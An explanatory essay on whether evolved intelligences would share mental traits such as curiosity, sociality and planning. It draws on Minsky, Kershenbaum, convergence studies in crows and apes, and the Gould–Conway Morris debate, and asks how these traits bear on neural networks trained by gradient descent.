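# Which mental traits would any naturally selected intelligence share, and would a machine trained by gradient descent share them?

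## How natural selection could make a mental trait universal

Some biologists, astrobiologists and computer scientists argue that if natural selection produced intelligent creatures on other planets, those creatures would share certain mental traits with humans, however different their bodies. They predict that the creatures would live in societies, communicate, be curious and work out what other creatures know and want. Each of these is a *predicted universal*, a mental trait that someone argues every evolved intelligence would have.

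We have no alien intelligence to examine, so the evidence comes from animals on Earth whose lineages diverged long ago, from mathematical models and, more recently, from machines. Engineers have used gradient descent, rather than natural selection, to make artificial neural networks that can hold a conversation and play strategy games. These networks allow a comparison that biology alone can't provide. A network should tend to acquire a trait that comes from problems any capable creature has to solve, but it could lack one that comes from selection itself.

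### Natural selection

A population changes by natural selection when individuals vary, offspring inherit the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and raise more pups. The pups inherit the long legs, so long legs spread over the generations.

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection in their best-known form in 1970 and in a different form in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection*. In the 1970 version, offspring inherit their parents' success at reproducing, whereas in the 1978 version they inherit their parents' traits. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, prefers the later version for ordinary cases. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable,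 the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success by then.

"More offspring" also leaves out time, since reproductive success depends on how fast organisms reproduce as well as how many young they have. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves two offspring, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B only by √2, about 1.41. If they start in equal numbers, there will be 32 As for every B after ten days.

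None of this depends on DNA, carbon or the Earth, so the biologists Levin, Scott, Cooper and West could use it to reason about aliens. One of the four set out their argument for a general audience in The Conversation. A living thing, unlike a rock, looks designed. It has many intricate parts that work together to keep it going and to copy it. Selection is the only known process that yields such design without a designer. A simple molecule that copies itself might escape selection, either because it copies so perfectly that no variation arises or because it copies so badly that any improvement is soon lost. Anything more complex and adapted must be a product of selection, or of a designer that is itself a product of selection. This conclusion is hard to reject, partly because the four biologists would hardly count an object with no adaptation as life.

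On Earth, complexity increased when organisms that had lived independently merged into a new kind of individual. Genes joined into genomes, single cells into bodies and, in a few cases, insects into colonies. Such mergers last only when something removes the conflict between the parts. The cells of a human body cooperate because they are clones, all descended from one fertilised egg. The four biologists infer that complex aliens would also consist of parts that once lived freely, themselves made of such parts, with some mechanism at each level to remove conflict.

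These predictions concern adaptation and levels of organisation. The predicted cooperation is between genes or cells, so a solitary hunter fits the predictions as well as a herd animal does. Nothing about curiosity or language follows from them, so predicting mental traits, as the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum does, requires further premises about the problems that evolving creatures face.

### Gradient descent

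An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training often begins with random weights. The network receives examples and produces outputs, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong those outputs are. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to all the weights would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process many times. The new weights are w − η∇L(w), where w is the current weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss (the direction of steepest increase) and η sets the step size. Most training uses a random sample of the data at each step, which is why the method's full name is stochastic gradient descent. A language model is a network that engineers train this way to predict text, most of it written by humans. They usually then train it further by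 reinforcement, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The lack of a population separates gradient descent from natural selection more clearly than the lack of random variation does. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights of a single network, which has no rivals and leaves no offspring. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) includes gradient descent in a general account of processes that build up improvements step by step. It also records the objection that the changes are not random, since the gradient biases them towards improvement, and compares this with the breeding of domestic animals. But Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection can work on directed variation, even when it is directed towards what is useful, so this bias is a poor way to distinguish gradient descent from selection.

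Another difference, which matters more for minds, is that evolution works at two levels. Selection changes genes, and genes build an animal with a brain. The animal then learns until it dies, when most of what it learned is lost. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes evolution as an outer process that searches over learners, each of which starts from scratch and takes billions of learning steps before the outer process takes one. Training a language model has no such outer process. It sets the weights directly, and people use the finished weights. Pope is discussing how suddenly AI abilities might grow, but the same contrast bears on motives. Genes cannot store the solution to every situation an animal will meet, so selection should favour drives, built-in motives to do something for its own sake, which steer the animal's learning. A process that adjusts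 behaviour directly may have less need of drives, but this is only a presumption, since nothing in gradient descent prevents it from producing them too.

Selection can also shape machines. Programmers can evolve networks by testing a population of them, keeping the best performers and adding random noise to their weights to make the next generation. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) combines the two methods, using a genetic algorithm across generations and gradient descent within each network's life, without passing on the learned weights. This is closer to how animals evolve and learn than language model training is.

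### The form of the argument

Arguments for a predicted universal differ in subject but share a form:

1. Natural selection favours whatever solves a certain problem, P.
2. Every evolved intelligence faces P.
3. A mental trait, T, is the only solution to P, or the easiest.
4. Therefore every evolved intelligence has T.

The usual evidence is *convergence*, the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. For example, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs both evolved flippers. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, the philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015) point out that inferring from such a case that large swimming animals anywhere would evolve flippers requires three assumptions: the problem is pervasive in the history of life, it has few possible solutions, and selection can reach them from wherever a lineage starts.

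The last assumption is easy to miss, because "selection favours T" sounds like "T will evolve". An experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows the difference. In 1988 researchers founded twelve populations from a single clone and fed them on a small supply of glucose. The growth medium also contained citrate, which the bacteria could not use in the presence of oxygen. Being able to use it would have been a great advantage. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that one population acquired the ability after more than 31,000 generations, while the other eleven still lacked it after 65,000. Using samples frozen along the way, the researchers restarted the successful population from sixteen points in its past and let it evolve again, thousands of times in all. The ability returned only in populations started from clones of generation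 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve, and selection for using citrate could not have favoured that mutation in advance.

Biologists call this *contingency*, the dependence of an outcome on historical accidents. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made it famous with the thought experiment of replaying the tape of life, which he thought would produce something quite different. Contingency is often explained by picturing a landscape in which height represents reproductive success and selection pushes populations uphill. If there is only one peak, every population reaches it, but if there are several, a population can get stuck on a low one because it would have to go downhill before it could climb a higher one.

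Selection can sometimes override differences in history, though. Researchers took clones from the same twelve populations after 2,000 generations and moved them from glucose to another sugar, maltose. At first some clones did much better than others, but they became nearly equal within 1,000 generations. Blount and his co-authors surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that such repeatability is common among populations with a recent common ancestor and weakens as their histories diverge. This makes predictions about aliens less certain, because they share no ancestor with anything on Earth.

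Even a trait that can evolve may not spread through a whole species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that sometimes a variant does well only while it is rare, so two variants settle into a stable mixture. If boldness and caution worked like this, selection would keep both in the species, and neither would become universal.

The claim that every evolved intelligence faces P is also hard to support, because how often a trait has evolved on Earth is a bad guide to how widely it would evolve elsewhere. Flowers have evolved special shapes for pollination by beetles more than 20 times, but those shapes depend on there being beetles. Powell and Mariscal contrast this with vessels that carry water, which evolved far fewer times but depend on physics that holds on every planet. A mental trait that helps an animal outwit its companions raises the same worry, since only animals with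 companions face that problem.

The aye-aye and the woodpecker are a good counterexample to the idea that T is the only solution. Both find grubs in dead wood, dig them out and eat them. The woodpecker uses its beak, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its teeth and a long thin finger. Each lineage solved the same problem with what it had inherited.

Powell and Mariscal regard image-forming eyes as among the strongest cases on the other side. Light is everywhere, the laws of optics allow few workable designs, and complex eyes have arisen many times in distant branches of the animal kingdom. But the light-sensitive cell may have arisen only once, and whether it would arise again is an open question. Comparisons between animal minds have a similar problem, because birds and mammals, for instance, inherited nerve cells and the basic plan of the brain from a common ancestor. Similar lizards on different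 Caribbean islands are an even weaker case. They began with nearly the same genes and the same way of growing a body, so their resemblance is little evidence about life that began with neither.

The evidence needed depends on how strong the conclusion is. "Common" means that many evolved intelligences would have T. "Nearly always" means that T would appear in almost every history of life that produced intelligence. "Required" means that no intelligence could evolve without it. If T is merely the easiest solution to P, the argument supports "common", or "nearly always" if the alternatives are much harder to reach. Showing that T is "required" means showing that no other solution to P would work, which no number of examples can do. A single clear exception disproves "required", but T can still be "common" if there are many exceptions.

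### What the trait is, and where it comes from

A word such as "curiosity" can refer to a useful behaviour, to the mechanism that produces it, or to valuing something for its own sake. An animal may explore new places because exploring tends to turn up food. A particular circuit in its brain may produce this behaviour. The animal may also want to explore even when it is full and safe. Evidence that it explores does not show which mechanism is responsible or whether the animal values exploring for its own sake.

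Of these, behaviour is the safest to predict, since different mechanisms can produce it. For example, insects have evolved a drum-like ear more than 20 times, and vertebrates have one built by quite different means. If hearing is defined more loosely, as any specialised way of sensing vibrations and acting on them, it becomes far more likely to recur elsewhere. But Powell and Mariscal note that the vaguer the trait, the less interesting the prediction. "Every intelligence gathers information" is probably true, but it barely helps us predict whether an alien would wonder at the stars.

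When an animal and a machine share a trait, the cause may be the optimising process, the *task environment* (the problems, resources and other agents that a learner or lineage must deal with) or the copying of human data. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts great weight on the process. It argues that gradient descent would give different results from natural selection even in the environment of early humans, and supports this by observing that most evolved organisms are also unlike humans. But that observation counts equally against selection as the source of a distinctively human trait. Selection also made all the creatures that lack the trait, so the trait probably owes more to the human lineage and its surroundings.

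In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists drives for status, dominance and reproduction, which he traces to natural selection, alongside a drive for self-preservation in a dangerous physical world. This list mixes the effects of selection with those of the environment. Reproduction is central to selection, but danger is part of the environment, and a robot trained by gradient descent among cliffs and predators would have to deal with it too. To separate the effects, researchers would have to change the training method while keeping the environment fixed, then change the environment while keeping the training method fixed.

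Language models add the third possibility, that whatever selection and social life put into human beings can reach a machine secondhand, through human text. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison excerpts on his weblog, Karpathy calls such systems ghosts rather than animals, because they learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. Human writing is full of curiosity, friendship and guesses about other people's thoughts, so a model that learns to predict it will reproduce a good deal of all three. But learning to predict what people say about betraying a friend, for example, doesn't show whether the model has anything like loyalty. A network that came to act as if it were curious without learning from any human text would be better evidence that the problem itself calls for curiosity.

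## Two predictions about alien minds: Minsky's and Kershenbaum's

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and Arik Kershenbaum, a Cambridge zoologist who studies wolves and dolphins, both concluded that intelligent aliens would think in ways humans could recognise. Minsky reasoned from the limits that every problem-solver faces, and Kershenbaum from natural selection. The difference matters for machines because a trained network also faces limits but did not evolve by natural selection.

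### Minsky's economics principle

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that humans and aliens could converse if the aliens were willing to cooperate. He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, such as building a spaceship, and to do so quickly. He estimated that flight took a trillion bird-years to evolve, while people needed only hundreds of person-years to achieve it. A bird's inherited skill at building one kind of nest doesn't count as intelligence in this sense, because the bird can't apply it to new problems.

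Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky's economics principle is that an intelligence must therefore develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and be able to remember the procedures that work.

His case for objects rests on a calculation. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about a quadrillion. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could rarely use what it had learned. If it divides scenes into objects that stay much the same, it can apply what it learned in one scene to another. It also needs less brain, because the same machinery can deal with each object in turn, and a smaller brain requires less food and leaves the animal more agile.

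Causes and goals have a similar use. When many small influences act together, their combinations grow too fast for any creature to track, so it has to find parts of the situation where an action's effects stay local. A goal then lets it judge whether it is making progress. Minsky drew here on the General Problem Solver, a theory Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, in which a solver replaces one difficulty with several smaller ones. He admitted he could not prove that every intelligence must work this way, but he knew of no other idea as powerful.

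He listed seven ingredients that he expected intelligent aliens to use:

- subgoals, to break hard problems into simpler ones
- sub-objects, to describe things by their parts and relations
- cause-symbols, to explain how things change
- memories, to accumulate experience of similar problems
- economics, to allocate scarce resources
- planning, to organise work before filling in the details
- self-awareness, to provide for the problem-solver's own welfare

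Self-awareness fits the argument least well. The other six traits make hard problems easier, while self-awareness helps a problem-solver look after its own welfare. It only has to do that if nobody else does, and a network's owners supply its electricity and repairs. Minsky gave another reason to expect self-awareness, though. A mind that looks for a cause behind every event will also look for a cause of its own ideas, and it will need a name for that cause, such as "I".

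The list does not include companions or curiosity. Minsky thought aliens could communicate with us, but he did not argue that they must have evolved among others of their kind. His prediction is about how a mind organises its knowledge, and it would also apply to a solitary mind.

### The search through small machines

The economics principle explains why the ideas of objects and causes are useful, but aliens might have found other ideas that work equally well. Minsky's sparseness principle is meant to rule this out. It holds that every evolving intelligence will find certain ideas, because any alternative with the same uses is far more complicated.

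Minsky's evidence came from Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the simplest tables one by one. Some machines stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck repeating the same steps. Minsky reports that the few that did something more interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a simple form of counting.

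Minsky inferred that a mind that grows by trying out simple processes will find counting long before any alternative. He also argued that it can't find a slightly different arithmetic. If someone leaves out the number 4 and declares that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Making everything else consistent with the change brings back the old numbers under new names. Minsky explained that there are few short sets of rules and each has a vast number of consequences, so a slightly different set of consequences rarely follows from another short set of rules.

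But the search was small. According to Wolfram Science's *History of Turing machines*, Minsky and others studied all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols around 1961. This is probably the same search, since *One-sided Turing machines*, also from Wolfram Science, names Bobrow as Minsky's partner in that case. Such a machine can be in four situations (two states times two symbols), each allowing eight instructions (two next states, two symbols to write, two directions to move), which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 machines. With three states there would be 12⁶, or nearly three million. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who wrote these notes, adds that Minsky's group examined too few machines to discover the more complex behaviour that he himself describes.

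So the experiment is decent evidence that counting comes early, at least for machines that write symbols on a tape. Other things might be simple for a brain made of nerve cells. The experiment also provides no evidence about objects, causes and goals, which Minsky only suspected were as isolated as arithmetic. He warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes very complex machinery in the brain.

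Minsky began by calling his arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. We might not understand the concerns of much older aliens, although those aliens would perhaps still have to keep track of space and time. He also guessed, from the single case of Earth, that humans probably developed a large intelligence in some likely way, since they were the first here to do so.

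### Kershenbaum's chain

Kershenbaum, in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), assumes that complex life anywhere evolves by natural selection. The biologist David Barash pressed him on this in a Nautilus interview, *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021). Kershenbaum replied, like Levin and the other biologists, that no alternative is known. He added that selection starts so easily that most planets with life would have it even if another mechanism existed.

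He then describes a sequence of events that he thinks could happen on many planets. Early life takes its energy from non-living sources. Some organisms begin to eat others, and movement evolves. Social behaviour follows, then communication, intelligence, language and finally technology. Each step needs its own mechanism, and some of these are much better understood than others.

**Movement.** An organism that doesn't make its own food has to go and get it. In Carroll's podcast *Arik Kershenbaum on What Aliens Will Be Like*, Kershenbaum argues that a world without predators is unstable, because sooner or later some mutation will let one organism exploit another. Early animals on Earth may still have gone a couple of hundred million years without much predation, until the Cambrian explosion about 540 million years ago, when most of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record. Predators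 and prey then benefited from legs, shells and eyes.

**Social behaviour.** Animals may live together simply because they all benefit. In Garget's University of Cambridge feature *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Kershenbaum gives the example of meerkats, whose groups protect them from predators and help raise young. His other mechanism is *kin selection*. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result, because the relatives may carry the same gene. The usual condition is rB > C, where r is their relatedness (1/2 for full siblings), B is how many more offspring the relative has, and C is how many fewer the helper has. If an animal has one fewer offspring because it helps a full sister, the gene spreads only if she has more than two extra.

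In Quanta Magazine's interview *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, Kershenbaum concedes that we don't know what aliens have for genes, so their social lives may be completely different. He may be conceding too much, because natural selection requires inheritance, so offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble strangers. As he told Carroll, even a bacterium that reproduces by splitting is more closely related to its immediate descendants than to distant ones. Kin selection could therefore operate wherever natural selection does. But that doesn't make a species social, since many animals on Earth have relatives and live alone.

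**Communication.** A signal is useless until somebody can detect it, and the ability to detect it is useless until somebody sends it. Kershenbaum's answer is that senses evolve first, for other purposes. Animals could hear movement around them before any of them called to each other. Predators and prey compete for information, since each gains by detecting the other and by remaining hidden, and this competition sharpens the senses that signals later use. He rules out telepathy for the same reason, as no animal would have had a use for sensing brain waves before others began to transmit them. (Whether animals with conflicting interests can trust each other's signals is a separate problem, which signalling theory addresses.)

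**Intelligence.** Kershenbaum thinks intelligence in general evolved because animals have to make decisions quickly as food moves away and predators approach. He explains intelligence like ours by *reciprocity*, helping those who help in return. An animal that does this has to remember who cooperated and who cheated, then decide whom to side with and against whom. He told Carroll that such social demands were probably almost the only driver of human intelligence, though he acknowledged that this is contentious. If he is right, a colony of clones would be unlikely to develop our kind of intelligence, because its members would have too few conflicts with each other.

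This step also depends on what intelligence is. According to Literary Hub's *How Animal Intelligence Helps Us Speculate About the Alien Mind*, if intelligence is one general ability, we should expect aliens to have it in much the same form as we do. If it instead consists of many abilities, each suited to its own problem, like an archerfish's skill at shooting down insects with a jet of water, we might not even recognise an alien's intelligence.

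Kershenbaum defines language as the ability to communicate an unlimited number of concepts, and he believes only humans have it. He hypothesizes that it may have begun when it became useful for one ape to propose to another that they gang up on a third the next day, but he is not sure how anyone could test this. Technology needs language because building something like a spaceship requires people to work together.

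### Where the chain is weak

The book presents the last step, technology, as close to inevitable. Kershenbaum writes that "it is hard to see how any other outcome is possible," in a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* on Overcoming Bias. Yet he told Nautilus that dolphins will never be technological, even though they are extremely intelligent and have complex alliances and communication, and that other planets may be swarming with such creatures.

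A series of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five steps from movement to technology had an 80% chance of following the one before, only about a third of the planets where the series began would reach technology.

The chain is much more convincing in reverse, starting from technology. A species that has built a radio telescope must have been able to share complicated ideas, so it must have had companions and something like language. Kershenbaum reasons this way about sex. He can't predict that it will arise on any particular planet, but he would infer that it had if he saw a complex ecosystem. Since radio signals are one of the few ways we could detect distant aliens, he may well be right about the ones we are likely to find. But a universal trait has to be present in every evolved intelligence, including those without technology, such as dolphins.

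The biologist Anna Dornhaus argues in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that life elsewhere may well become as complex as life on Earth, and that some of it may learn, use tools and predict the behaviour of social partners. But she doesn't expect this to lead to intelligence in the human sense, a conclusion that fits the dolphins better.

Kershenbaum goes beyond technology to predict philosophy, art and literature, and even families and pets. The Quanta interviewer objected that art may have no survival value, and cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that music is a kind of accident. Kershenbaum replied that our ancestors sang, danced and told stories long before they did science, because these activities bound groups together and passed on useful ideas, and that they could do the same for aliens. But a group can bond in other ways. *Xenopsychology* (Freitas, 1984)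 describes a society, imagined by the entomologist Edward O. Wilson, of insect-like beings more intelligent than people. Wilson's list of its practices includes education, law, medicine, trade, cannibalism and mutual regurgitation, but not dancing, joking or folklore. Freitas thinks even parental love would be missing unless the aliens met at least some of four conditions: warm blood, few offspring, helpless young and flexible intelligence.

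The interviewer also pointed out that humans, dolphins and octopuses are all descended from one early animal, so their intelligence may not be independent evidence. Kershenbaum answered that this ancestor was "a little slime ball" and that nearly every animal alive is descended from it, so if intelligence came from there, far more animals would have it. This is a good answer to the claim that humans, dolphins and octopuses inherited intelligence itself, but a weaker one to the claim that they inherited something that made intelligence easier to evolve, like the earlier mutation in the citrate experiment. His answer also implies that selection does not usually produce much intelligence, since nearly all of that ancestor's descendants have little of it.

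### Designed minds

Kershenbaum devotes one chapter to designed life. In an extract published in Nautilus, he imagines aliens who leave self-copying robots on an empty planet. A robot gazelle would know that longer legs are better and build them into its offspring, rather than wait for a helpful variation to arise by chance. It could pass on what it learned in its lifetime, as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, writing before Darwin, believed animals did.

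Some familiar traits might then disappear. Kershenbaum borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that artificial intelligences would not need antlers, peacock feathers or birdsong, since they could send the same message by something like email. But robots living in different places would still need different bodies, copying might still introduce errors, and resources would still run short. Above all, the robots would compete with others as clever as themselves, so selfishness would be an advantage whenever it went unchecked. Kershenbaum attributes this to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

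Cataneo (2021), in *Book Review*, remarks that this chapter contradicts the book's main premise. The chapter at least shows how much of the book depends specifically on natural selection. Designed robots would still use social strategy because they would still compete, but kin selection need not apply to them, since a robot with foresight can choose whom to help without regard to shared genes.

Weird Things' *will all the aliens we meet end up being robots?* (2021) argues that designed minds would not do well without play. Its author agrees with Bostrom that such minds would not waste time on hobbies, but sees this as a fatal weakness because play and boredom are signs of the creativity a species needs to adapt. The post also assumes that AI solves only very narrow problems, which fairly described many systems in 2021 but does not fit current language models. The argument about play does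 not depend on this assumption, but it leaves open whether a machine could be creative without playing.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson objects to Kershenbaum's prediction because of the timescales involved. He expects humans to meet expansive aliens in roughly a billion years. The whole evolutionary sequence Kershenbaum describes, from the first predators to the present, took less than a billion years on Earth, and its language stage began within the last million years. Hanson thinks natural selection will stop mattering to our descendants within about a thousand years, because they will design and choose most of their stable features. Aliens old enough to meet us would have been designing themselves for millions of years, so he sees no reason to expect them to have pets, books and child-care like ours.

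Hanson finds Kershenbaum's appeal to game theory unsatisfying. He agrees that competition and decay would continue, but says the book is mostly about what natural selection has done on Earth and contains little about competition in general. Kershenbaum also argues that we see no sign of robots overrunning the universe, just as bacteria have not overrun the Earth. Hanson answers that life has used up most of the chemicals it can use, and that mountains remain only because bacteria lack the technology to turn them into more bacteria. We haven't seen any aliens, so the absence of expanding ones is poor evidence that the aliens we eventually meet will be like us.

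Hanson does grant that aliens probably had a history like ours up to our stage, at an abstract level, and he is fairly sympathetic to the idea that human-level technology requires predation, social life, language and something like sex. Kershenbaum replied on Twitter in April 2021 that their views were not far apart, that he had confined life after biology to a single chapter, and that as a zoologist he was also interested in aliens without technology. This is a reasonable defence of the book's subject, but it doesn't support his prediction that the intelligent aliens we might meet will have pets and books.

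### Trained machines

Kershenbaum contrasts blind selection with deliberate design. A network trained by gradient descent fits neither description well, because engineers choose its data and loss function, but nobody plans its weights the way the robot gazelle plans its offspring's legs.

If Minsky's economics principle is sound, it also applies to a network trained by gradient descent. The network has a limited number of weights and sees a limited number of examples, so it too should gain by dividing the world into reusable parts. Minsky wrote that treating one description as part of another is what makes thinking possible in computers as well as in people. But the pressure to do this depends on how tight the limits are, and a large enough network can memorise many of its examples. The sparseness principle also requires the search to reach simple solutions. Minsky and Bobrow chose to try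 the simplest machines first, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a large network together. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether it still tends to reach the simple solutions, for instance by comparing the internal representations of separately trained networks.

Kershenbaum's argument applies to a trained network only where the network faces the same pressures as an animal. Kin selection doesn't apply to ordinary training, since a single network has no relatives to help. Reciprocity could apply to any learner that deals repeatedly with others and can gain or lose by it, and a robot among moving objects would face pressure to decide quickly. A language model that learns to predict text faces neither pressure directly, although the people who wrote the text faced both. A thousand copies of one model working on the same project would be more like Kershenbaum's colony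 of clones than a troop of chimpanzees, unless somebody gave them conflicting goals.

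## Crows and apes: is intelligence a repeatable outcome of evolution?

Corvids (crows, ravens and jays) and great apes are the standard example of intelligence that evolved more than once. Some species in each group make tools, and some appear to plan ahead. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago and had a very small brain, so they almost certainly did not inherit these abilities from it. If the two groups evolved similar ways of thinking independently, that is evidence that evolution produces intelligence repeatedly. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar their minds are and how independently they evolved.

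### Tools and planning

New Caledonian crows, from an island group east of Australia, use twigs and leaves to pull insects out of wood. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive crows a straight wire and a hooked one. When the male carried off the hooked wire, the female, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket. The researchers then supplied only straight wire, and Betty bent it and got the food in nine out of ten trials.

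The experiment became famous as evidence that a bird could understand what a hook does. Later field experiments showed that wild New Caledonian crows bend pliable twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have applied a habit of her species to a new material. That would still be flexible behaviour, but it requires less understanding than knowing what a hook does.

Planning is harder to test, because the animal has to act now to meet a later need. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested five bonobos and five orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. They blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose among two suitable tools and six useless ones, and then made the ape wait in another room for an hour. The apes took suitable tools with them and brought them back more often than expected by chance. Two of them also did so after a 14-hour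 wait.

In that experiment, though, the right tool had always been the one that led to grapes, so an ape might have kept it because it had come to like it. Boeckle and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use*, addressed this by using apparatuses that needed different tools. A crow saw one of them with food inside. Five minutes later it could choose from five objects, and ten minutes after that it could reach the apparatus. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen over tools that had been useful before and over a low-value piece of food. Boeckle and colleagues concluded that planning for a specific future task can evolve convergently.

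Simple learning can produce much of this behaviour. In *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018), Lind simulated the ape experiment, and a similar one with ravens, using a model that learned only by association. When an action led to food, the model raised the value of both the action and whatever it had encountered just before. Over many trials the tool itself became valuable, so the simulated animal picked it up and kept it. Lind showed that the behaviour of apes and ravens in these two experiments can't rule out associative learning, but not that they actually learn this way. The later crow experiment is harder to explain this way because the most valuable object changed with the apparatus.

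Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that psychologists can settle such disputes with their current approach to cognition. Most psychologists define cognition as the use of internal representations, which stand in for absent things and which the animal can manipulate to solve a problem. An experiment's results can be consistent with such representations, but another mechanism could always have produced the same behaviour, and researchers do not agree on what would count as proof. Barton and Barrett cite tool selection by New Caledonian crows as one example of a debate that remains open.

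Barton and Barrett also object to the categories themselves, remarking that people ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows. Planning, reasoning and working memory are concepts from the study of human thought, and researchers in the mid-twentieth century developed them partly to reproduce human intelligence on computers. Looking for these abilities in a crow, they argue, can only show how far the crow resembles a human.

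Barton and Barrett would rather study how an animal's senses and movements guide what it does. They doubt that anyone can draw a line in the brain between perceiving and thinking. For example, the first visual area of a macaque's cortex is 51% of the size of a human's, but the later visual areas are only 14% of the human size. Those later areas also take part in attention, working memory and processing numbers. Much of the growth that researchers attribute to cognition may therefore be growth in visual processing. Since bodies and senses vary so much between species, they expect minds to diverge more than the usual approach suggests.

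This seriously weakens the claim that crows and apes share a mechanism, but it affects claims about their behaviour less. A crow that picks the right tool for a task it will face ten minutes later has solved a problem, whatever we call the process. But people chose that problem because they find planning impressive, and two animals could both solve it while having little else in common.

### Two ways to build a forebrain

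If crows and apes evolved their abilities separately, their brains may show signs of it. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a layered sheet of tissue. Birds have no neocortex, and their corresponding neurons form clusters. Both structures belong to the *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain, and contain similar three-stage circuits. One group of neurons receives sensory signals, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

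Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, investigated whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that labels newly formed neurons, to work out the order in which the circuit forms. In one of the chick's two circuits, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. This chick circuit also grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the mouse circuit does. In mammals, that part mostly produces the amygdala and an area that processes smell.

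The researchers then compared which genes were active in each type of cell. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen other neurons' activity, were much the same in chicks and mice. Excitatory neurons, which make up the three stages, had diverged. The researchers concluded that the two circuits evolved separately but came to work similarly. Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025).

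This conclusion depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit must develop the same way in all the ancestor's descendants. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers count cells as inherited if the same genes are active in them, wherever they develop. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* describes the same contrast between inhibitory and excitatory neurons, but it also reports that neurons in two separate regions of the bird pallium become more alike as they mature, so a neuron's starting place does not always determine what it turns into. Some bird neurons also resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

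So the forebrains of birds and mammals probably combine inherited parts with arrangements that evolved separately. These experiments are only indirect evidence about crows and apes, since they involved sensory circuits in chicks and mice. But they make it more plausible that a brain without a neocortex can have similar abilities.

### Gould and Conway Morris

Gould's thought experiment about replaying the tape of life drew on the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils in the Canadian Rockies from the early history of animals. Many of its creatures look nothing like any animal alive today. Gould thought that nobody who saw them at the time would have expected the vertebrates to succeed.

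The philosopher Rachell Powell, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on convergence as a natural experiment, told Carroll that the first steps in an embryo's development become hard to change once later steps depend on them. The body plans that happened to survive early on therefore limited everything that came afterwards. A later example of such chance is the asteroid that helped to end the age of dinosaurs, without which mammals might never have taken over.

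Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, in *Convergent minds*, give the example of *Pikaia*, a small animal they describe as the ancestor of modern vertebrates. If it had died out, there would be no fish, crows or apes. They add that Gould was mainly concerned with animals' body shapes. He could be right about those even if minds tend to evolve repeatedly in whatever bodies are available.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris did much of the detailed work on the fossils that Gould wrote about, but came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he argued that if humans had not evolved, something very like them would have emerged sooner or later. His central argument, quoted in Rolston's review *Inevitable Humans* (2005), is that all the main properties that characterise humans are convergent and life on Earth still has about a billion years left, so a creature with those properties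 will eventually appear. His evidence is a long list of features that evolved more than once, including eyes, ears, legs and wings. Marsupials, for example, evolved their own versions of rodents, moles and cats. He also thought that planets suitable for this kind of evolution might be extremely rare.

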